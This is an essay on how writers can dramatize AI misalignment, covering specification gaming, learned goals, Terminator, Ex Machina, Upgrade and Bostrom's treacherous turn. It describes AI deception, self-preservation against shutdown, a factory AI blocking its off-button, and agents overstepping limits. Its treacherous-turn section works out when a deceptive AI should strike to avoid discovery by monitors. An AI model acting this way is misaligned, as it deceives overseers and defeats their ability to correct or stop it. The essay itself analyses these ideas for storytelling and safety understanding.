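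The score improves by the same amount whether the system hides a minute of waiting or saves one, and hiding it is easier because it takes no doctors. The hospital could end the late registrations by starting the clock with a sensor on the door. But then the system might send a doctor to greet each new patient and count that as the start of treatment.

The example doesn't require a powerful AI, and a human manager with a bonus at stake could think of the same trick. This helps a writer because the audience already understands the temptation. The example's weakness is that bad hospital statistics are a scandal but not yet a catastrophe.

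### The dispute over literal-genie stories

Yudkowsky thinks writers should now avoid stories in which the machine does what people asked for but not what they wanted. In a 2023 comment under *AI Fables*, a post about writing fiction on AI risk, he calls such stories a "mindsink". He wrote about such machines himself before deep learning, when it seemed possible that people would control an AI's preferences. He now believes nobody knows how to make a superintelligence want any particular thing, or how to give it preferences that will last as it becomes smarter. A story about a badly worded wish skips this problem by assuming the machine will adopt the wish as its goal.

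Another commenter disagrees, arguing that the stories matter because they show how important it is to get the wish right. The commenter adds that deep learning might never lead to human-level AI, and that if it does, people may still find a way to give such systems orders or preferences. The doubt about deep learning looks weaker now than it did in 2023, but the point about orders and preferences doesn't depend on it.

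AISafety.info mentions a different reason for doubt: today's language models seem to understand what people mean. A current chatbot asked to find cheap hamburgers for lunch would probably not order two tons of beef. Rojas points out that a passenger who wants to reach the airport as quickly as possible doesn't need to tell a human driver not to run anyone over. If machines also understand this much, the literal genie is out of date. But a machine can understand an intention without acting on it. The hospital's system could know that the managers want patients to see a doctor sooner and still register them late because its training rewarded late registration. Such a machine is also more frightening than one that misunderstands.

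Both sides of the dispute are partly right, because they have different machines in mind. Developers of present-day systems do choose scores, and some have chosen badly. Brookings cites YouTube's recommendation system, which maximized engagement by promoting controversy and misinformation. A story about a bad score describes this kind of harm well. But Brookings also describes all current AI systems as pursuing the goals we give them "with relentless efficiency". Yudkowsky's objection applies to that claim, because the score used in training isn't necessarily the goal the system ends up with.

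After a literal-genie story, people think about how they would have phrased the wish. If Yudkowsky is right, no phrasing would have helped, so they are thinking about the wrong problem.

Some writers have tried to improve the genie. In an extract from the serial novel *Soul Bound*, which a reader posted in the same discussion, a singer called Kafana practises on three genies. The second looks for loopholes, and when she wishes for a tasty sausage, he kills her with it. She defeats him by asking him to read her mind and do what she would approve of if she understood all the effects. The third is helpful and immensely powerful, but he grants only one wish and will never change course. When she asks him to maximize human happiness, he shows her crowds of drugged people in cages. When she asks for meaningful lives full of fun, he shows her humanity wiping out alien species to make room for more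 orchestras.

A friend explains that she has never worked out what she thinks about the hard cases, such as how much an animal or an alien should count. This is an improvement because it moves the fault from the wording of the wish to the wisher's values. It doesn't answer Yudkowsky, though, since the third genie still takes the wish as his goal.

### Why a learned goal is harder to show

*AI Fables* points out that tales of djinn and golems already illustrate what researchers call outer misalignment, where the stated goal is wrong. Its author would love to see a fable that does the same for inner misalignment, where the system learns a goal different from the stated one. Such fables are scarce for good reasons.

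A badly worded order can be spoken as dialogue, so the audience can compare it with the result. A learned goal isn't written down anywhere. Training adjusts a huge set of numbers inside the system until its behaviour scores well, and no one can simply read the goal off those numbers. A character who announces what the machine "really wants" is therefore claiming knowledge that the engineers probably wouldn't have. Gilfoyle is more honest when he offers his theory about the deleted software, then adds that neural networks are "sort of a black box, so we'll never know for sure".

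The story also needs at least two situations, one where the right and wrong goals lead to the same behavior and one where they don't. Suppose the invented hospital fully repairs its score, so that only real waiting counts. During training, waits are short whenever the waiting room is empty, so the system might learn to get patients treated soon or to keep the waiting room empty. For a year nobody can tell which it learned, because both goals lead it to call in doctors when the room fills up. Then the hospital gives it control of the front doors, and a flu epidemic begins. If its goal is to get patients treated soon, it calls in every doctor it can find, but if its goal is to keep the waiting room empty, it locks the doors.

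On screen, the first of these situations looks like a hospital where everything is fine. The writer has to make the audience notice the empty waiting room without telling them why it matters, and then trust them to remember it. Viewers who miss it will take the locked doors for a malfunction or malice.

The fault in the agent that Shah and colleagues trained became visible as soon as the bot it followed took a wrong route. A film could stage this kind of fault in the same way, by tying the machine's success to something viewers can see, such as a person it always works beside, and then sending that person somewhere they shouldn't go. Viewers would understand the fault from the machine's movements before any of the characters did. This takes more screen time than Mickey's broom, but it shows a machine failing because it skilfully does something nobody told it to do.

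### Why did only one machine fail?

Whatever the fault, the writer also has to explain why it hasn't already caused the same disaster elsewhere. The economist Bryan Caplan raises this problem in *AGI Will Be Just Like Subservience Except*, his review of a film about a household robot that turns murderous.

In *Subservience*, a man called Nick buys a robot named Alice. He wants to watch *Casablanca* with her as if she had never seen it, so he tells her to delete the film from her memory. This requires him to reboot her by hand, which somehow lets her reprogram herself. His wife also tells her that the best way to help people is sometimes to ignore what they say they want. Alice starts killing, while millions of other robots go on building skyscrapers, looking after children and performing surgery without any trouble. Caplan objects that if two such trivial events were enough, "such rampages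 would be happening all the time!"

To see how serious the objection is, suppose there are a million household robots, and each year one owner in a thousand reboots a robot after asking it to forget a film. If that were enough to cause a rampage, there would be about a thousand rampages a year, and the manufacturer would have found the fault long before Nick bought his robot.

The older stories do better on this test. HAL fails because it has to keep a secret specific to its mission, and a computer of the same model on Earth has no crew to deceive. The humanoids don't need an explanation, since they all behave the same way. VIKI controls the other robots, so one fault affects them all. Son of Anton is a one-off, assembled from several people's code during an emergency.

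Caplan also expects real advanced AI systems to serve their owners obediently, because customers want that and companies will design for it. He writes that these systems may break or cope badly with new situations, but won't develop desires of their own. This leaves out goal misgeneralization, in which a system remains capable in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. Millions of well-behaved robots are also less reassuring than they seem. If they are copies of one model, they have all learned the same goal, and they may all go wrong when they meet the same change. A film that took this seriously would show every Alice in the city failing in the same week instead of a single rogue robot.

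When only some copies fail, the difference between them can be part of the story. Citing the company's own investigation of the OpenAI break-in of July 2026, Rojas reports that some agents gave up on test problems they apparently couldn't solve. Others put more reasoning effort into the task and tried increasingly risky ways to complete it. The agents that tried hardest caused the trouble. Their persistence is a more plausible cause than a deleted copy of *Casablanca*, and a more worrying one, because customers would pay for it.

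## Writing an opponent that does not hate anyone

Once a writer has decided what is wrong with the machine's goal, the hero still needs someone to fight. In most thrillers this is a person who wishes the hero harm. Malice explains the attack, so the hero can guess what the villain will do next. It also gives the villain threats and confessions to make, and it gives the audience someone to be angry with, which makes the villain's defeat feel like justice. An indifferent optimizer provides none of this. It has no interest in the hero as a person and gains nothing by explaining itself, and the audience would get little satisfaction from seeing it punished.

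### Hatred and the flooded anthill

Perhaps the most hateful machine in fiction is AM, in Harlan Ellison's short story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967). Humans built AM to fight a world war, and it hates them for giving it a mind and leaving it trapped, unable to use that mind freely. It has killed everyone on Earth except five people, whom it has tortured for 109 years. When the narrator helps kill the other four out of mercy, AM turns him into a soft, mouthless creature that can't harm itself.

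AM's hatred also keeps the characters alive. A machine whose only goal was the planet's metal would have no reason to keep five starving prisoners alive, so the story would have no narrator.

The physicist Stephen Hawking, answering readers' questions on Reddit in 2015, wrote that the real risk from AI was competence rather than malice. He compared it to a person in charge of a hydroelectric project, who probably doesn't hate ants but will still drown them if their anthill is in the area to be flooded.

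An ant that survived could describe the water but not the engineer, who never thought about ants. Films about floods and volcanoes work without a villain, but a flood doesn't react to what the characters do, whereas a capable AI system would plan around people who tried to stop it. If the ants learned to chew through the dam's cables, the engineer would call pest control. She would then be killing ants deliberately, still without hating them. A story about misalignment usually needs an opponent like her. She is harder to write than a flood or AM because audiences are used to taking deliberate harm as a sign of ill will.

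The ants in Hawking's analogy can't threaten the dam that floods their anthill, so the analogy suits an AI so far ahead of us that our resistance doesn't matter to it. A writer who wants a second act has to give the humans some way to disrupt the AI's plans.

Horror films have long used attackers without a clear motive. In an NZ Herald article, Dana Calacci, a professor of human-centred AI, compares AI to Michael Myers in the *Halloween* films and the birds in *The Birds*. Viewers never learn exactly why these attackers kill, which produces a feeling that the critic Mark Fisher called "eerie". Calacci says AI tools feel eerie because "when things happen, there isn't a cause". A writer can therefore frighten people with indifference. But a misaligned system's behaviour does have a cause in its goal and training, even if nobody has found it yet. If a film never hints at one, viewers may see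 the machine as a kind of curse that no engineer could have prevented.

### Why screen machines resemble people

In 2023 several big films had a hostile AI, including *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One*, *Heart of Stone* and *The Creator*. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher then at Oxford, told Empire that all AI movies get it "really, really wrong". He complained that these films are "made by humans, for humans and, generally speaking, about humans".

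In *Hollywood Totally Lied to Us About AI*, the novelist and former film critic Scalzi explains that inventors have built mechanical figures since antiquity, but mostly as entertainment, and those figures had no minds of their own. So storytellers who wanted a thinking machine borrowed its mind from the monsters of myth and literature. In his account, the Terminator is a golem, which can't depart from the mission inscribed in it. The machines of *The Matrix* are vampires that feed on human hosts. The AI companion in *Her* is Galatea, the statue that came to life for the sculptor who loved her.

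Scalzi's examples also show that a writer can borrow from old monsters without making them malicious. A golem hates nobody, and a vampire may bite people only because it is hungry. Of the three, the golem is closest to an indifferent optimizer, but golems are usually too dim to plan. A writer would have to combine a golem's lack of feeling with a chess player's foresight, and folklore has few models for that.

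### The dispute over *The Terminator*

Many people who write about AI risk reject any comparison with *The Terminator*. On a podcast in 2021, the journalist Kelsey Piper said the real risk doesn't look much like the film, and mocked stories in which robots "develop a deep loathing for humanity". In a 2018 interview with Yudkowsky, the podcaster Sam Harris called spontaneously malicious AI a "cartoon fear". Yudkowsky complained about journalists who put a picture of the Terminator on every article about the subject.

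The essay *AI Risk Is Like Terminator; Stop Saying It's Not*, by a writer called skluug, quotes all three and disagrees with them. In skluug's view, the films start from the core worry about AI, which is that it may become more powerful than people and may not share our goals. Skluug also argues that the hatred critics object to isn't in the films, because Skynet, the military computer that starts the war, acts to protect itself.

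The dialogue mostly supports skluug's view. In the first film (1984), a soldier from the future explains that Skynet "saw all people as a threat, not just the ones on the other side". In *Terminator 2* (1991), its operators panic when it becomes self-aware and try to shut it down, and Skynet fights back. It coldly calculates that a Russian counter-attack will destroy its enemies at home, so it fires its missiles at Russia.

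Hatred is clearest when an attacker makes an effort to be cruel and gains nothing else from it, as AM does for 109 years. Skynet's machines rarely do this. The first Terminator kills other women named Sarah Connor, but only because it found the name in a phone book and doesn't know which of them is its target. The T-1000 in the second film stabs Sarah and tells her it knows this hurts, but it is trying to make her call her son. The best evidence of spite comes a little later, when she runs out of ammunition and the T-1000 wags a finger at her.

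Self-preservation explains Skynet better than hatred does. But skluug goes too far in treating self-preservation as an instrumental goal, because neither film gives Skynet a further goal that survival would serve. It wakes up and defends itself much as an animal would. The soldier's line suggests a more interesting explanation that the films don't develop. On that reading, a defence computer trained to spot threats on the other side applied its training too widely and began to see threats on both sides.

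skluug suggests that critics may be thinking of *The Matrix*, whose villain gives a speech comparing humanity to a plague. Another likely reason is what the Terminator looks like. A viewer who has forgotten the soldier's explanation will still remember a metal skeleton with glowing red eyes. Later sequels also gave Skynet a human face. In *Terminator Salvation* (2009) it explains its plan to one of the heroes through the image of a scientist on a screen.

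skluug accepts that time travel is absurd and that the war in *Terminator* is roughly a fair fight in which the machines never do anything especially clever, presumably because there would be no film if humans had no chance. Neither objection concerns hatred, and skluug concludes that the real danger is "worse than *Terminator*" rather than unlike it. skluug also cites a Vox article in which Dylan Matthews argued that an AI disaster would be creepier than the film, using two scenarios by the researcher Paul Christiano as evidence. Christiano replied that his second scenario "really is more like *Terminator*". He had described AI systems seeking influence, which he meant to include control of the military, but Matthews had taken it to mean persuasion.

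Skynet's motive is the part of the Terminator films closest to safety writers' own argument, so it is a poor reason for them to reject the comparison. The fair fight between humans and machines is a better reason, because audiences who expect a fair fight will also expect a resistance that can win it.

### A body, a voice or a human ally

Writers usually make up for missing malice by giving the machine a body, or at least a voice. Chris Weitz, who wrote and directed the AI horror film *AfrAId*, told the NZ Herald that personifying our fears about technology is "one way of coming to grips with them". It is also practical, because an actor can play a scene with a robot and the hero can fight it. RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, describes the AIs of film as "doubles or parallels of humans", able to read and respond to emotions decades before real systems could.

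In *The Matrix* (1999), the machines as a group have no particular feelings about people, whom they keep in pods as a source of power. Such a system can't hold a conversation, so the film gives the speeches to Agent Smith, a program in the form of a man in a dark suit. In one scene he takes out the earpiece that connects him to the other agents and tells a prisoner that he hates this place and can't stand the smell. His hatred seems to be private, and he hides it from his own side. The film cleverly combines an indifferent system with a hateful villain, but audiences remember the villain rather than the system.

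A body also suggests that the danger is in one place. When the hero crushes the Terminator in a hydraulic press, the immediate threat ends. A real AI system could be running as thousands of copies in several data centres, so destroying one robot would achieve little. A voice without a body, like HAL's, avoids part of this problem, but even a calm voice makes viewers listen for feelings behind it.

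Another option is to leave the machine bodiless and give it a human ally. In the seventh *Mission: Impossible* film, *Dead Reckoning Part One*, an AI called the Entity works through a man named Gabriel, who killed a woman in the hero's past and kills another during the film. The hero can't physically fight software, so he fights Gabriel on the roof of a train.

An AI could plausibly have a human ally, because a system without hands needs people to do things for it, and it could pay, persuade or deceive them. But the audience's anger then goes to the ally. Gabriel has a history with the hero and believes in what he is doing, so viewers learn much more about why a man would serve the Entity than about why the Entity acts as it does. They may conclude that the danger lies in traitors. A writer can reduce this problem by making the ally ordinary, such as a contractor who installs some equipment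 because he was emailed instructions and paid on time. He is a less compelling villain than Gabriel, but viewers who can't blame him will have to consider the system that sent the email.

### A machine that only defends its task

In an online discussion about films on AI risk, one commenter described a science fiction novel whose title they had forgotten. Inspectors make a routine visit to a fully automated factory, which perceives them as a threat to its work and attacks them. As far as the commenter remembers, the inspectors fight back and eventually turn it off.

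The commenter thought this would make a good film and added a button that shuts down the whole factory. The designers told the factory to turn itself off if anyone pressed the button, but forgot to tell it to let people reach it. A character would explain this to the others so the audience would understand that the machine isn't rebelling.

A plot about an AI-run factory can have robots, corridors and a clear objective without the AI hating anyone. Suppose the AI expects to make another million parts and estimates a 1% chance that a visiting inspector will press a button that permanently stops production. The visit therefore reduces expected output by 10,000 parts. If barricading the corridor to the button uses only 200 parts, the AI will do it. It has no reason to follow an inspector who gives up and goes to sit in the canteen.

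A good scene could be set in the canteen, where one inspector eats a sandwich unharmed while the machines attack everyone who walks towards the button. AM would attack the inspector too, because it hates people. When the characters notice the pattern, they can work out the factory's goal from its behaviour alone and start to predict what it will do. That gives them the kind of knowledge that a villain's motive usually supplies.

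The forgotten command makes the plot a literal-genie story, so viewers will think the designers needed only one more line of instructions. But if the designers had ordered the factory to keep the corridor clear, it could have cut the button's wire instead, because being switched off would still mean a million fewer parts. A film could show this by having the designers add the missing command halfway through without solving the problem.

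The other drawback is scale. Confining the factory to one building, where the inspectors can find and press the button, makes the fight fair again. A more capable factory wouldn't wait for inspectors to arrive. It might forge a clean inspection report or get the agency defunded, and then the commenter's description of a machine "defending itself, not attacking" no longer means much. Skynet in *Terminator 2* is roughly this factory with nuclear missiles.

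### Company leaders as villains

Scalzi expected films to portray AI differently because of chatbots that confidently give bad advice. In the autumn of 2026, Hollywood instead turned to the people who run technology companies. Siegler (2026), in *Tech CEOs*, describes the new films as "searching for Dr. Frankenstein, not his monster". They include Aaron Sorkin's *The Social Reckoning*, about Facebook, and a nearly four-hour documentary about Elon Musk. Gizmodo, in *Tech CEOs Are This Fall’s Favorite Movie Villains*, welcomes them as a break from bad guys with complicated backstories. In TIME that November, Chow's *How Movies About Tech Turned Dystopian* (2026) suggests that the films could harm the industry's AI ambitions or backfire on Hollywood.

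The film most directly about AI is Luca Guadagnino's *Artificial*, which premiered in New York in October 2026 and opens in American cinemas on December 25. It follows Ilya Sutskever, a gifted young researcher who leaves Google to found OpenAI with Sam Altman, Musk and others. According to The A.V. Club's *Artificial doesn’t pull punches in its scathingly comic look at OpenAI’s origins* (2026), Altman pushes the company to grow at the expense of its founding ideals, and Sutskever has to stand up to the man who had been his loudest supporter. The review compares Altman, played by Andrew Garfield, to a Bond villain.

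Unlike an indifferent machine, Altman has ambitions, can charm and betray people on camera, and gives audiences someone to be angry with. Critics disagree about how well this works. Ryan (2026), in *In 'Artificial,' Luca Guadagnino Thinks We Are All Pretty Much Screwed*, says the film does a great job of explaining who its characters are and what motivates them. ScreenAnarchy's *New York 2026 Review* (2026) finds few genuine human interactions in it and complains that Sutskever has only one trait, focus on the task at hand. These faults are surprising in a film that uses people to make its subject more human.

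The AI itself gets less attention. Yorke (2026), in *'Artificial' Is a Horror Film of Our Horrific Times*, writes that the film focuses on AI about as much as *The Social Network* focused on Facebook, "which is to say, not much", and considers this a strength. Guadagnino seems to agree about the emphasis. The People's Movies' *Guadagnino “Unsurprised” At Amazon Dropping New AI Movie* quotes him telling an Italian interviewer that for him the issue isn't artificial intelligence itself.

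Inventing a company also avoids a problem with villains from real life, who can have business ties to the studios that would make the film. Amazon MGM Studios backed the $40 million production of *Artificial* and then dropped it. Bogen (2026), in *We saw ‘Artificial’ before everyone else*, attributes this to Amazon's extensive business with OpenAI, and reports that Netflix, A24 and other companies stayed away from the film before the distributor Neon bought it.

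### Does a human villain hide the problem or name its cause?

According to ScreenAnarchy, *Artificial* argues that the dangers of AI come from the moral failures of the people who made it. In Bogen's reading, the film portrays AI as an extension of its makers' ambition, without their hesitation or compassion. If this is right, its AI has a different fault from the one safety researchers worry about, because a machine that faithfully extends a ruthless man's ambition is aligned with him, however dangerous it is to everyone else.

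Human choices are still part of the cause. People decide how fast to build the system, how much to test it and whether to listen to those who object. The A.V. Club's review describes Altman as choosing speed over safety. Developers find some faults only by testing, so that choice makes a disaster more likely. Competition also encourages speed. According to Den of Geek's *The AI Doc Dreams of Making a Better Future*, incentives like those that made social media addictive are now driving something like an arms race between companies, and even nations, to build human-level AI first.

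A writer can test how much of the danger a villain causes by replacing him with a decent person. In an invented example, five companies are building systems that could escape human control. One has a reckless leader and a 10% chance of causing a disaster, while the other four are careful and have a 4% chance each. If the chances are independent, the probability of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.90 × 0.96⁴, or about 23.6%. If a careful leader replaces the reckless one and that company's chance also drops to 4%, the probability falls to 1 − 0.96⁵, or about 18.5%. The villain therefore accounts for about a fifth of the danger in this example. His share would be larger if his haste had forced the others to hurry, and smaller if careful development hardly reduced the risk.

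In the OpenAI break-in of 2026, people chose to run the test and were responsible for its safeguards, but nobody told the agents to attack another company. A film that blamed everything on an executive would have trouble explaining why the agents did it.

*The Social Reckoning* comes closer to joining the two causes. As The A.V. Club's *Hollywood's finally ready to show the true face of tech villains* (2026) describes it, a whistleblower warns that Facebook is harming its users, and nobody acts because the algorithm is working as Mark Zuckerberg mandated. It promotes whatever gets shares and engagement, which is often content that makes people angry. Viewers don't have to pick between the human story and the technical one, because the algorithm pursues a badly chosen score and the villain is the person who chose it and won't change it. This wouldn't work if the system had learned its goal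 without anyone choosing it, because the whistleblower would have no such decision to expose.

To dramatize a goal that the system has learned, a writer could include the reckless executive but have him dismissed early in the story. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, and he was back within days. In a fictional version, the dismissal could last. A careful successor slows the work down and does everything the safety team had asked for, but the system keeps pursuing the goal it learned the year before.

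## Using the machine's deception to build scenes

A system that is still pursuing last year's goal under a careful new boss has a reason to hide that goal, because the boss would retrain it or switch it off. Deception is the easiest part of misalignment to stage. It needs two characters, a secret and eventually a reveal, and it can take place in one room. It also partly makes up for the machine's lack of malice, since a liar wants something from the person it lies to even if it doesn't hate them.

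### When a hidden goal comes into the open

*Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, explains the idea with a story. Driverless trucks and military drones cause some fatal accidents, but fewer as the systems get smarter. People conclude that smarter AI is safer AI. Then a research group builds a much more general AI and tests it in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep it from doing damage. As the AI gets smarter, its behaviour inspires more confidence. The data contradict the people who still object, and their movement has been wrong for years. The researchers let the AI out, and disaster follows.

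In what Bostrom calls the treacherous turn, an AI strikes "without warning or provocation" once it is strong enough. Good behaviour in the sandbox proves little, because friendly and unfriendly AIs both have reason to behave well there.

When the AI acts depends on how likely its developers are to discover its goal. For example, it might have a 10% chance of success if it acts now and 90% if it waits two years undiscovered. If the risk of discovery is *q* per month, waiting succeeds with probability 0.9 × (1 − *q*)²⁴.

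| Risk of discovery per month | Chance of success if it acts now | Chance of success if it waits two years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 71% |
| 5% | 10% | 26% |
| 10% | 10% | 7% |

Waiting is better as long as the monthly risk of discovery stays below about 8.7%. But the machine could also act somewhere in between. Suppose its chance of success rises steadily from 10% to 90% over the two years, and the monthly risk is 5%. The best time to act is then after about sixteen and a half months, when an attempt would have a 65% chance of success. The risk of being discovered before then lowers its overall chance to 28%.

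This helps a writer, because a machine that might be found out should act before it is sure of winning. The humans then have a real chance at the climax. Closer monitoring makes the machine act sooner. If its risk of being found out is 10% a month, its best time to act is after about six and a half months, when an attempt would succeed only 32% of the time. A suspicious engineer who doubles the checks could therefore provoke the attack and also cause it to fail.

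The calculation assumes that the machine gains nothing by cooperating honestly. Alignment Forum's *Treacherous Turn* observes that a weak agent may prefer to cooperate because it benefits from trade. If cooperation would reliably get the machine half of what it wants, it would do better to cooperate than to take a 28% chance of getting everything.

A treacherous turn doesn't have to begin with a lie, either. Bostrom imagines an AI whose goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. At first it can please him only by giving helpful answers and earning money. Later it becomes smart enough to see that electrodes in the pleasure centres of his brain would work better. It wasn't pretending when it was helpful earlier, so an actor playing this machine would have no deception to conceal in the first half of the film.

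One objection to Bostrom's story is that a machine will probably be bad at deception before it is good at it, so developers should catch clumsy lies from weaker systems. Another is that good behaviour could never prove a machine honest, because a treacherous one would behave the same way. This is a fair objection to judging machines by behaviour alone, and it means developers need other evidence, such as an understanding of how the system works inside, but it doesn't make treachery less likely.

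### *Ex Machina*

Alex Garland's *Ex Machina* (2014) comes close to dramatizing Bostrom's sandbox. Nathan, the head of a search-engine company, has built a robot called Ava and keeps her locked up in his remote house. Caleb, a programmer at the company, believes he has won a competition to spend a week there. Nathan asks him to talk to Ava and judge whether she is conscious. The film consists mostly of these conversations, and the SF Encyclopedia entry on *Ex Machina* notes that the lack of action sequences let Garland keep to a very small budget.

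Ava wants to get out. Nathan has left her one way to do it, winning Caleb over, because he wants to see whether she can. She causes power cuts that disable the cameras, and during them she warns Caleb not to trust Nathan.

| Stage of the film | What Caleb believes | What Nathan believes | What the audience knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early sessions | He is examining Ava | He is testing whether Ava can use Caleb | Roughly what Caleb knows |
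| The last evening | Ava loves him, and Nathan may have overheard their plan | He has discovered the plan in time | Less than Caleb, who has already reprogrammed the doors |
| After Nathan's death | Ava will let him out | – | What Caleb knows, until she leaves |

Each of the three main characters deceives someone, and the two men eventually admit it. In Scraps from the Loft's *Ex Machina (2014)*, a transcript of the film, Nathan tells Caleb that he picked him for his search history and overheard him through a battery-powered camera. Caleb replies that he suspected as much, so he changed the locks the night before. Ava never admits to deceiving Caleb. After killing Nathan, she asks Caleb, "Will you stay here?" and then leaves him locked in.

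Minutes before the escape in *Ex Machina*, Nathan warns Caleb that Ava may be pretending to like him because she sees him as a way out. Nathan is right, but he has lied to Caleb all week and the film has shown him drunk and cruel, so the warning is easy to dismiss. Nobody believes Bostrom's objector either, because earlier alarms proved false. A writer can put the truth in plain view by giving it to a character the audience has good reason to distrust.

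Several scenes read differently on a second viewing. When the power comes back after Ava's first warning, she goes straight into small talk about books, as if she had been in the middle of a sentence. At first this seems to prove that she trusts Caleb, because she is fooling Nathan for Caleb's sake. Later it shows how easily she can perform, and she may still be performing when the cameras fail. She also complains that their conversations are one-sided and asks Caleb about himself. He tells her he is single and that his parents are dead, which sounds like friendship but is also what she would need to know to use him. In another session she detects his lies from his face, which he can't do with her.

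Caleb even guesses that Nathan is using misdirection. He asks whether Nathan gave Ava sexuality as a distraction, like a stage magician's attractive assistant. Nathan later tells him he was right about the assistant, but he is referring to a different trick. Nathan tore up Ava's drawing in full view of a camera so that neither Caleb nor Ava would notice him installing a new camera.

Some of what Ava says is true, because a good liar tells the truth when it doesn't hurt the plan. She tells Caleb that if she got out she might go to a busy traffic intersection to watch people, and at the end of the film she does.

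The film gets something important right about safety testing. Nathan designs a test for manipulation, Ava passes it, and he interprets the result correctly, but he still dies because he has misjudged his own control over the building. SlashFilm's *Alex Garland And Oscar Isaac Explain And Dissect The Ending* quotes Garland as saying that people who are being outsmarted don't know it at the time. But Caleb's change to the locks defeats Nathan, so the film doesn't need Ava to be vastly more intelligent than he is.

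Garland also had experts check the script. In Scientific American's *The Inner Lives of Robots*, he recalls one of them objecting that a Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person, requires the machine to be hidden. Garland wrote the objection into the film. Caleb raises it, and Nathan answers that the real test is whether Caleb still thinks Ava is conscious when he can see that she is a robot.

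The film is a less clear story about misalignment because Ava has an ordinary reason to escape. Nathan plans to wipe her memory, and a human prisoner in her place might lie and kill too. Garland sees her that way, and he told Scientific American that sentient machines would have rights and that people shouldn't try to control them. According to Den of Geek's *Why Alex Garland Changed the Ex Machina Ending* (2020), he shot and then cut a moment showing a helicopter pilot as Ava perceives him, with pulses in place of speech. He thought it would encourage viewers to see her as "a cold bad robot".

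The shot would have brought the film closer to a warning about an alien mind. Without it, viewers have to judge Ava mostly by what she does, as the characters do. Bleeding Cool's *Ex Machina Director Shares His Take on the Film's Ending* reports that Garland left one hint of sentience, a scene in which she smiles while alone. Only the audience sees the smile, and since Ava has nobody in the room to deceive, it is better evidence than anything she says to Caleb.

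### When the machine's plan is the plot

In Leigh Whannell's *Upgrade* (2018), attackers kill Grey's wife and leave him paralysed. An inventor, Eron, gives him an implant, STEM, which restores his movement and then starts talking in his head. It offers to help him find the killers, and in his first fight it asks for temporary control of his body. Later it tells him that Eron is trying to shut them down and sends him to a hacker, who removes the restriction that made STEM ask for permission. At the end Eron confesses that he has been under STEM's control and that STEM arranged everything, including the attack. Grey's mind retreats into a dream in which his wife is alive, and STEM walks away in his body.

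In *Upgrade*, Grey thinks he is the hero of a revenge film, and so does the audience for most of the film. Each step toward his revenge is also a step in STEM's plan, so the writer gets a full second act without revealing the opponent. The film follows the treacherous turn more closely than *Ex Machina* does, because STEM is useful and polite until it no longer needs permission, and then it acts without asking.

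The plan is much less plausible. It depends on Grey surviving a shooting, accepting the implant, wanting revenge and breaking down at the right moment. At a 2015 panel covered by Medill, Northwestern University's journalism school, Stuart Russell said people have a problem if a system with different goals can look further ahead than they can. But even a system that looks further ahead can't predict every accident. A more believable STEM would have many possible plans and take whichever opening Grey gave it. The film also gives STEM a human motive, the wish to become human.

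In "Plaything", a 2025 episode of the series *Black Mirror*, a person does most of the deceiving. Police question Cameron, a former games journalist, about a murder in the 1990s. He killed a man who had been tormenting the digital creatures in a computer game, and he has spent the decades since giving them more computing power. He turns out to have got himself arrested on purpose, because the creatures need him inside the police station to reach a government computer.

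Only Cameron tells the detectives and the audience what the creatures want. He adores them and says they will bring people peace, and the episode ends before anyone can check. This is less satisfying than Eron's confession but more realistic about how little a human accomplice might know.

### Should the audience know?

Alfred Hitchcock's usual advice was to tell the audience about a danger in advance. In Hitchcock Zone's *Alfred Hitchcock at the AFI Seminar roundtable (18/Aug/1972)*, he describes four people talking about baseball for five minutes before a bomb goes off under their table. An audience that doesn't know about the bomb gets a dull conversation and ten seconds of shock, while one that knows spends the five minutes wanting to tell them to stop talking about baseball. Bordwell (2013) notes in *Hitchcock, Lessing, and the bomb under the table* that the playwright Gotthold Lessing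 made much the same case in the 1760s, and that Hitchcock made an exception for stories whose main attraction is a twist ending.

A film about a deceptive machine could build suspense around a safety test by first showing the machine's hidden goal, then having a researcher read out excellent test results while her colleagues applaud. Viewers would learn that a machine can pass a test without being safe. But they would have seen a scene that nobody in the laboratory saw, and might unfairly conclude that the researchers were fools.

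A film that aims for surprise would show viewers the same test results the researchers see and let them be reassured too. When the machine's behavior changes, viewers learn how convincing the evidence was, because they believed it themselves. This is fairer to the researchers, but the lesson comes late, and some viewers may remember the twist without remembering the test.

A formal definition of suspense shows why worthless tests are hard to dramatize. *Suspense and Surprise* (Ely, Frankel and Kamenica, 2015) defines a moment as more suspenseful the more the audience's beliefs could vary after the next one, and more surprising the more those beliefs have just changed. Suppose a viewer thinks there is a 30% chance that a machine is deceptive, and knows that an honest machine always passes a certain test. If a deceptive machine passes half the time, a pass lowers the viewer's estimate to about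 18% and a failure raises it to 100%, so the viewer has a reason to watch closely. If a deceptive machine always passes too, the estimate stays at 30% and the test creates no suspense.

If a deceptive machine also always passes, the estimate stays at 30% after the test, so the scene has no suspense about the machine. Bostrom warns about this kind of test. Writers will be tempted to replace it with one that might catch the machine, which makes testing look more informative than it may be. They can use Hitchcock's method instead. If viewers already know that the machine is lying and that the test can't show it, they can worry about whether anyone will notice before the researchers rely on the result.

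### How deception in real systems differs

Films usually give a deceptive machine a second, true self behind the friendly one. An actor can play this, but a system can behave differently under test without having a second self. Muehlhauser (2021), in *Treacherous turns in the wild*, describes a case from about twenty years earlier. The computer scientist Charles Ofria was studying simulated organisms that copied themselves and mutated. He didn't want them to evolve faster copying, so he tested each mutant separately and deleted any that copied faster than its parent. Copying sped up anyway, because the organisms had evolved to stop copying while he tested them. His first fix failed, but a later one worked.

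These organisms were small programs that couldn't have planned anything. The ones that happened to behave differently in the test survived it, and their descendants did the same. Ofria discovered the deception when he noticed a rising number that he couldn't explain.

Researchers have also observed deceptive behaviour in present-day AI models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which makes good test results harder to trust. Some models have learned to mislead their evaluators because training rewarded them for being convincing rather than right. The Singapore Consensus also lists blackmail, which looks more like a film plot, but none of this evidence shows a model keeping one secret plan for years, as STEM seems to.

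A film also tends to have one liar, whom the hero can confront. But if training has taught a model to mislead people, every copy of it may do so without conspiring. An investigator would learn little from one copy's confession and more from comparing many copies' responses to the same question, with and without signs of a test. A writer could build the reveal from that comparison.

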